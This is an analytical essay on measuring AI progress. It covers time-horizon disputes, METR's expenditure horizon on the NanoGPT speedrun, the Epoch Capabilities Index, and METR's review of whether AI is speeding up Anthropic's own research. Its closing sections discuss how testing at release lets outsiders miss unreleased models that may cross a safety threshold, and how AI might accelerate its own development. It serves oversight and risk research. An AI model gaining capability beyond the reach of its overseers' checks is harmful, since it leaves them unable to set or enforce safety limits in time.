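*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour run in which the model worked unattended to speed up one of Google's software tools. Engineers rejected four of its optimisations and accepted two, which cut the time the tool needs to prepare long sessions by about 40%. Google chose this example to promote the model, so it isn't a typical success rate. It does show that a run can be useful even if reviewers reject most of its changes, which a count of successes and failures would miss. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří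 k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky* cites a Bloomberg report that some Google employees found Argon's coding uneven and doubted that its test scores reflected its abilities.

### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the company records prove the famous charts wrong about real work. He calculates that AI's 80% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He estimates that benchmarks imply horizons of roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts imply.

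Part of this gap comes from the benchmark figures Naam chose. He derived the horizons of six and nine hours, which nobody had measured, from a rule of thumb that links time horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the spring, METR measured an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That gap is still large, but it is less than half the one he reports.

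The two sides also define the length of a task differently. METR bases its lengths on how long newcomers to a project take, and on some repairs they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. OpenAI estimates how long "a human" would take. If that means its own researchers, familiarity with the project could account for most or all of a 15-fold gap. Naam acknowledges this problem but puts the effect at no more than tenfold. The range of 5 to 18 comes from only a handful of repairs, too few to establish how much of the gap familiarity explains.

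Some of the gap is surely real. Researchers at OpenAI can ask models for anything, and models do worse on messy tasks, so one would expect a shorter horizon on real work even if both sides measured task length the same way.

Naam's point about growth depends on the 80% bar. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check, using the same kind of curve that METR fits. If each group of tasks sits at the geometric middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a curve through the two success rates gives these horizons:

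| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the 3.6 months that METR reported for its tests in November. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which supports Naam. But the 80% figure is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it lies far outside their range. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. OpenAI's charts divide tasks into more than two groups, so Naam's estimate should be less sensitive.

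Impossible requests distort an 80% horizon much as broken tasks would distort a 99% one, so Naam's allowance for such requests matters a great deal. He has to guess how large it should be.

### How much improvement money buys

Much of this dispute is about human hours. In July METR (2026) proposed a measure in dollars, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

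Such a crossing point exists only if agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. METR compares this to picking apples. One agent can cheaply pick the apples on the low branches, but a second agent sent to the same tree finds those branches bare, so running the agent twice doesn't double the gain. If agents stop falling behind people at large budgets, there will be no expenditure horizon, and by many definitions AI will have automated that kind of research.

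METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. The work resembles what AI companies do, though on a far smaller scale. Muon, a training method invented for the contest, has since spread widely.

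METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to find out what people's improvements cost. They had spent about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI judge that read the code changes estimated about 16 hours per 1%, after METR corrected for its underestimates. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

Six models then tried to beat a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and most of the money went on computing time for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it reran their solutions, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster.

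These dollar figures depend heavily on what a person's 1% costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Under the lowest assumption, even the order of the two models changes. The true cost may well be above $2,500. One contributor mentioned spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which would add about 28 hours to each of his 18 records. Whether a model found anything at all is more trustworthy than any of the amounts.

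The maintainer of the speedrun would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas. He liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". Others worked only because they were tailored to the speedrun's target, such as a trick that stops updating part of the model once the model has almost reached it. Without the changes he would have rejected, Opus 4.8 keeps about 60% of its speed-up and GPT-5.5 about half.

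A horizon of $3,300 is small next to the roughly $250,000 worth of work that people had put into the contest. But cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. METR expects that cheaper experiments would not have lengthened its agents' horizons much, because the agents mostly lacked good ideas.

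Newer models may do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that the study didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have come out since, so the range from $0 to $3,300 describes an earlier generation of models.

The study also covered only agents working alone, while researchers usually work with them. According to Infobae, the researchers who led the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change, a kind of contribution that no expenditure horizon would measure.

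### A lower level and an uncertain slope

AI's performance on real work has clearly improved along with its benchmark scores. AI slowed programmers down at first but later probably sped them up, OpenAI's agents finished more of their tasks, and newer models found improvements in the speedrun when older ones had found none.

The evidence for the growth rate is much more limited because it comes from seven months at one company. It suggests growth almost as fast as METR's if the work only has to succeed half the time, but much slower growth if it has to be reliable.

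None of this field data supports the level of the test scores. METR's tests give public models a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, about 12 times the rough figure for real tasks at OpenAI. If horizons grow exponentially at a steady rate, this gap only delays real-world performance by about 3.6 doublings, which is 13 months at METR's rate or 18 months at the rate from OpenAI's records. The delay would be much longer for work that can't tolerate mistakes if reliability improves as slowly as Naam believes.

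If models reach a given level in tests a year or more before they reach it at work, the tests would be useful as an early warning. But relying on that delay assumes that dangerous tasks are as messy as research at OpenAI. Some, such as breaking into a computer network, may be closer to METR's tests, with a clear goal and an obvious sign of success.

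## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many tests on one scale

METR paid for thousands of hours of human work to build a scale that covers mostly software. Benchmark scores in many other fields already exist, and reusing them costs almost nothing. But tests saturate, so no single one can track progress over many years. GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, while o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

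*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. The method adapts item response theory, which statisticians developed to compare students who had sat different exams.

### From scores to a scale

Each model gets one number, its capability, and each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. A logistic curve, much like the one METR fits, connects them:

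expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 90% on the easy test. Solving the equation for A's capability gives the natural logarithm of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, which is 2.197. A also takes the hard test and scores 30%. The logarithm of 0.3 ÷ 0.7 is −0.847, so the hard test's difficulty must be 0.847 above A's capability, at 3.044. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 60%. The logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 is 0.405, which puts B at about 3.45. We can now predict how B would do on a test it never took:

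| | Capability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 3.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.20 | 90% | 30% |
| Model B | 3.45 | 97% (predicted) | 60% |

B's lead of 1.25 units corresponds to 7 points on the easy test and 30 on the hard one. The comparison works because A took both tests; without a model in common, there would be no way to link their scores.

The equation alone doesn't fix the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, and measure everything else relative to those values. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a different scale for the public index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

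Slopes vary a lot between benchmarks. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty on the public index, 145.4. But a model needs to gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do so on WeirdML. The best models have lately gained about 14 points a year. At that rate, they would go from 20% to 80% in 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

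Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, which covered only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with three or fewer scores. They then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduced the scores, which took a few seconds of computing. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version of the same equation, which also gives a range of plausible values for each model.

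### What the first version found

The models rank mostly as their users would expect. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. From 2023 on, the best available model's score rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The equation contains no dates, so the method did not force capabilities to rise steadily.

Extending the line gives about 4.4 units in October 2028. Ho and colleagues convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their conversion formula implies a 168-hour week, so 17 weeks would be about 70 working weeks.

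The forecast has held up so far. On the public scale, 0.55 units is about 13 points, so a model released ten months after GPT-5 should have scored about 161. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5. But ten months is a short test of a three-year forecast. The same method would have done slightly worse in September 2024, because a straight line fitted to the data available then underestimates scores for the following year, when reasoning models arrived.

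The scale also offers a way to estimate how fast training methods are improving. Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in one generation share the same training recipe. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, so the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

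That figure is very rough. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Each generation contributed only four models. The calculation also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test.

### How soon could anyone see an acceleration?

If AI begins to speed up AI research, the line should get steeper, and Ho and colleagues hope the index could give early warning of this. To find out how quickly it could do so, they simulated models and benchmarks, made the models improve twice as fast from a chosen date, and gave the method only the resulting scores. The method finds the best place to bend the line and reports an acceleration if the slope after the bend is at least a set multiple of the slope before it.

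With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the speed-up did. Raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The method's main weakness is false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, more than three quarters of its alarms would still be false. Ho and colleagues recommend using it together with other evidence to flag possible accelerations for investigation.

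In the real data, the trend line steepened in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The increase, a factor of 1.95, was just below the alarm threshold of 2.

Epoch AI found much the same in a separate analysis of the 17 models that set records between late 2021 and December 2025. Growth again sped up in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The best estimate of the speed-up is 85%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 210%, and the break could have come anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by less, about 40%, from October 2024. A 40% speed-up shortens a doubling time of seven months to five, while an 85% speed-up would shorten it to under four.

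The analysis came about 20 months after the break. Nobody had the method in 2024, so this delay isn't a fair test of how quickly it can detect a break, but the estimate of two to three months comes only from simulations.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures, fitting each curve to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data can't distinguish a single speed-up from continuing acceleration.

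These three measures are not independent confirmations, because the mathematics index includes FrontierMath and two other tests that also feed into the ECI. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which is built from WeirdML. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to reveal most breaks in the trend.

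Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that showed faster progress consist mostly of programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much, or at all.

Epoch AI updated the trend with data from September 1, 2026. Reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for earlier models. Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on the trend line. No model released in the next two months scored higher, but the trend is too uncertain to tell whether a pause that short is a slowdown. For a record-setting model in early December 2026, the 90% prediction band runs from 165 to 175 points. A model could be five months ahead of the trend and still fall within that band.

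### Claude Mythos Preview: a jump or a new trend?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that, on this version, the new model represented about six months' progress in two months. But when Naam converted Anthropic's numbers to the public scale, Mythos Preview came out at about 161, roughly on trend.

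Todd asks which of the two versions to trust, but a reader of his essay pointed out that Naam had used the same Anthropic data. Epoch AI's later figures suggest how both claims can be true. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February, about two points below the trend for the best models from any company. By early April, that trend was at about 159.6. A rise from 155 to 161 is five months' progress for Anthropic in two months, but it puts the company only about five weeks ahead of the overall trend, because much of the apparent acceleration was Anthropic catching up.

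The size of the speed-up also depends on where the new trend begins. *Section 2*, a reader's notes on Anthropic's report about the model, gives a range from 1.86 to 4.3 times the old rate. The lower figure comes from starting the new trend at Opus 4.5, and the higher one from starting it at Opus 4.6, which leaves only two models in the trend. With so few models, the estimate depends as much on when they were announced as on how capable they are. Six months' progress in two months is three times the usual rate, but if Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the rate would have been one and a half times the usual.

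The score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's calculation were too easy for Mythos Preview. In the worked example, going from 97% to 98% on the easy test corresponds to ten times as large a gain in capability as going from 60% to 61% on the hard one.

Todd also reports that Anthropic set its scale incorrectly, giving the value of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version, which Epoch AI uses. Epoch AI puts the October version at 134.3. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, Anthropic's scale would stretch the 15.7-point gap between the two models to 20 points and make every gain look about a quarter larger. This would inflate the scores of the newest models but not change the ratio between the new slope and the old, because both slopes would be stretched equally.

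Todd considers four explanations for the jump. It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it can't repeat. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Models might also be learning general skills that let them do longer and longer tasks, or AI might already be speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd finds the first two most plausible. Anthropic credited advances by its human researchers.

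He also named results that would help decide whether the jump was real. If it was, he expected METR to find an 80% time horizon of around six hours, but METR measured about four. He wanted to see whether the next big models would also beat the trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it later in April and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June, both well within the prediction band, so the public index showed no second break by the summer. But like any index of released models, it would miss an acceleration that had only appeared in a company's unreleased models.

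### What is a point worth?

Equal steps on METR's chart do not necessarily represent equal gains in ability. Critics of AI trend lines have the same doubt about benchmark points, because the choice of tasks affects how much a given improvement raises the score. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that ECI values mean nothing by themselves, but argues that the differences between them are meaningful, and that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

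That equality comes from the choice of equation. If three record-setting models, released a year apart, score 130, 140 and 150, progress looks steady. But when Epoch AI launched the index, its rule of thumb was that five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, if the first model's horizon is 20 minutes, the others' are 80 and 320 minutes, so the yearly gain grows from one hour to four. Both descriptions fit the same models, and no experiment can show which is the true picture of their progress.

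The index can also contradict people's impressions. Many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues put the first at about 0.6 units and the second at about 1.0, though which step was larger depends on what is measured. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, and warn that their data on early models are sparse.

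The objection is weaker against a sudden break in the trend. Converting the scores smoothly to other units can bend a straight line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. The ratio of the speed just after the corner to the speed just before it is also the same in any units. So if progress abruptly sped up in 2024, the choice of units can't explain it. But smooth curves fit the data almost as well as a corner does, and a smooth acceleration can vanish with a change of units.

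Some evidence suggests that the index is more than an artifact of how it is calculated. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which are measured in a familiar unit, time. Individual benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62%. This is a good reason to prefer the index to a typical single test, but it doesn't prove that the index or the time horizons measure general ability, since both rely heavily on programming.

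A model's score can change even when the model hasn't, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together and new results or changes of method can shift them. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but in the data from September 2026, GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. Shifts of a point or two hardly matter for charts of long-run progress, but a rule that took effect at 165 points would have to specify which edition of the index to use.

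### The choice of tests and the scores companies publish

Ho and colleagues checked whether their growth rate depended on a few benchmarks by recalculating it 100 times, leaving out a random selection each time. The rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the trials, so the result isn't driven by one unusual benchmark. The check can't correct for a collection that leans towards mathematics and reasoning, because a random subset would usually lean the same way.

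The weighting is also partly arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even with the same questions and answers. Mistakes in the tests carry over into the index too. FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in the index, looked harder than it was because of its faulty problems.

Companies can raise their models' scores on the index by publishing only good results. Suppose model B from the worked example also took a second hard test, with the same difficulty and slope, and scored only 40%. Its capability would be 3.04 with both results, but would stay at 3.45 if its developer did not publish the second one. The difference of 0.4 units equals about nine months of progress at the paper's rate. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores.

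Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that companies tune their models to the tests they advertise. Among benchmarks created since 2024, they compared nine that leading companies had reported with ten that they hadn't. Models scored as 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large, so this could be chance. With so few benchmarks, the check could easily miss a moderate effect. It would also miss training that helps on a whole type of task, because that raises scores on both groups.

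Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of the five researchers, so a company whose models appear in the ranking helped design the method. Unlike with FrontierMath, outsiders can check the work, because the code and scores are public. Anyone who distrusts a benchmark can remove it and rerun the calculation.

### One number for uneven abilities

The equation gives each model a single capability value, as if a model that is better at one thing were better at everything. This works surprisingly well for benchmarks with scores from more than 40 models, where the predictions account for 81% of the variation in scores on average.

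The errors differ between model families. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. When Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data without assuming a single ability, he found two main components. One resembles the ECI, and he called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Two models with the same ECI score can therefore be good at quite different things, and a highly specialised model may score low even if it leads its field.

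This matters most for early warning, because danger can come from a single ability that advances ahead of the others. For Mythos Preview, Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on that index, compared with an estimated lead of about five weeks on the general index.

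## METR inside Anthropic: what scores of unreleased models showed

Public trend lines leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic let METR staff examine its records, including data on some of these models, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was worried that if AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly.

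METR had already seen that a company's own summary can be weak evidence. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a staff survey. METR objected that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since Claude Opus 4.6 was released.

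### What METR could see

The new assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

According to extracts quoted by Zvi, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, records of how efficiently it had trained its models over the years, and figures for its computing use, its staff numbers and its spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items.

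METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so a single timeline can include both released and unreleased models.

The scores for the unreleased models are Anthropic's own. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the models, so it couldn't check the scores by testing the models itself. Epoch AI once made such a check on a Claude model and measured a GPQA Diamond score 10 points below the one Anthropic had announced.

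### About twice as fast, with wide error bars

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis also change the estimate:

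| What goes into the estimate | Growth since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier calculation, without the newest ones | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The 1.7 comes from the technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own figure is higher because it added data from models Anthropic had not yet released.

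The last row of the table is the most troubling. If points at the top of the scale are worth less than METR's main analysis assumes, the past year's gains shrink and most of the acceleration can disappear. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so we can't determine which is right from the benchmark scores alone.

METR therefore based its overall judgment on the interviews and internal records as well. Most of the project staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3, and some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

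METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out and because progress depends on growth in computing power. Zvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR listed reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The AECI covers mostly work that a computer can check, so it may overstate Anthropic's progress on other work. But it has sometimes understated the growth in what models achieve in the real world, and some of the growth rates METR saw had recently risen further.

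### Why other companies' models lower the figure

Like any ratio, the estimate of 1.4 for all developers depends on the starting rate as much as on the current one. Earlier growth would have to be about 36% faster to bring 1.9 down to 1.4 without changing the recent rate.

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. The first is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would mean that its progress before October 2025 was faster than it looked and that the acceleration since then is smaller than 1.9. The second is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Tuning would then have inflated the rivals' scores, and Anthropic's trend would be the better guide to real progress.

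Public evidence isn't enough to decide between these. Ho and colleagues looked for signs that companies tune their models to the tests they advertise, and found a difference small enough to be due to chance. But they pooled the leading companies, so their check couldn't show whether Anthropic differs from the rest.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a simpler explanation for Anthropic's low starting rate. The rate of progress nearly doubled when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but the speed-up was at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed nothing like it at the time. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. METR may therefore have measured the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later.

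This would explain why the figure drops when OpenAI's models are included, since their progress had already sped up before October 2025. It would also make the result much less alarming, because adopting a better training method makes a company's line steeper only once. The line could keep getting steeper if the company's models were helping to build better models.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, because it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but the two disagree about 2026. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's line should now stay straight at its new slope. One year of scores is too little to tell whether it will, especially as the estimate of a single slope is so uncertain.

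### One jump or a steeper line?

Anyone following the public scores could see that Anthropic's progress had changed, but not whether Claude Mythos Preview was a single leap or part of a faster trend.

An invented example with round numbers shows why. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 14 points a year. In one story its rate doubles in October 2025. In the other, the rate stays the same, but Mythos Preview adds a one-time bonus of 7 points in April. The total gain since October 2025 would be:

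| Date | Steeper line | One jump |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 14 | 14 |
| July 2026 | 21 | 17.5 |
| October 2026 | 28 | 21 |

In April the two stories give the same score. By July they are 3.5 points apart, which is still hard to detect. For comparison, the uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro's score in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is almost 7 points wide. Only scores from later models can distinguish the two stories, and this becomes easier with time.

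Anthropic calculated that its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend. Claude Opus 4.7, the first model released after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above it. This seemed to suggest that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. But Opus 4.7 also scored lower than Mythos Preview, so its score is little evidence of how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

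Todd suspected an unusually large training run, which would also explain a one-time jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* says that in that case, once computing power was growing at its normal rate again, progress might slow too, though perhaps not all the way to its old rate.

The unreleased models' scores are evidence against a single jump followed by a return to the old trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic called the models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. They therefore cover the months in which the two explanations predict different scores. Zvi, who had always doubted the single jump, accepts that the public scores were consistent with it but thinks the internal ones are not. METR is confident that faster growth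 in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

The internal scores don't entirely rule out a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview also fits quite well, provided the line after it is 1.63 times as steep as the line before. Anthropic would still be progressing faster than before, but by less than METR's main estimate of 1.9 times. With only a handful of unreleased models, all scored by Anthropic, the choice between the two figures is largely a matter of taste.

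### What testing at release leaves out

Outsiders normally begin testing a model when its developer releases it. By then the developer's staff may have used it for months, including to build its successor. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and mentioned it publicly in a risk report on August 14. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had no plans to ship it, so unless that changed, a public index would never include it.

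A delay of the same length also hides more when progress is faster. On dprkay's reading of the chart, the new trend is about 29 points a year, so a three-month delay hides about 7 points of progress, compared with 4 at the earlier rate. If a safety rule takes effect at a certain score, outsiders who rely on released models will learn too late that a company has reached that score, and faster progress will put the company further past it by then.

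Unreleased models may not be far better than their public counterparts. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with models that are now public, and guesses that each pair comes from the same initial training. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. If that guess is right, much of what outsiders miss comes from the delay between a model's internal use and its release.

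Companies could remove most of this delay by publishing scores for internal models as soon as staff begin to use them. They could do this without giving anyone else access to the models. But rivals would learn how far ahead the companies are, and outsiders would have to trust the scores.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. Suppose Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, from 1 to 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company's rate without AI would be 1.2, perhaps because of new staff or better methods. AI then multiplies that rate by about 1.67.

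The interviews show how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. The Indian Express reports that most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers, though METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

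Staff also answered informal emoji polls on Slack. On average they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence.

The 12-fold and 2-fold speed-ups can both be correct. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take about half as long. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the job would still take 45% of the original time, so the total speed-up could never exceed about 2.2 times. Any further speed-up would have to come from the other 45%, such as time spent deciding what to try or waiting for a training run to finish.

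METR looked for such limits and found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, whether in new ideas, data or computing power for training and experiments, but it didn't rule them out. METR changed its understanding of the possible bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis.

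The 80% figure is the least well supported of METR's main figures, because it rests on the team's judgment and on evidence the public can't see, and nostalgebraist's explanation competes with it directly. It is hard to dispute that AI helps Anthropic's researchers, but any estimate of how much is still a guess.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The exact size of the effect matters because Anthropic has tied a rule to it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing risk as its models improve, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the version in force since July:

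- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa describes the private version's central estimate as just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

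METR has a point. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a figure like 1.3. The statement was still defensible as a best estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes it as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, and by the arithmetic above, the speedup from AI alone could be below 2 even when overall progress has doubled. But the threshold's first condition concerns overall progress, so a factor of 1.67 for AI alone wouldn't keep Anthropic under it.

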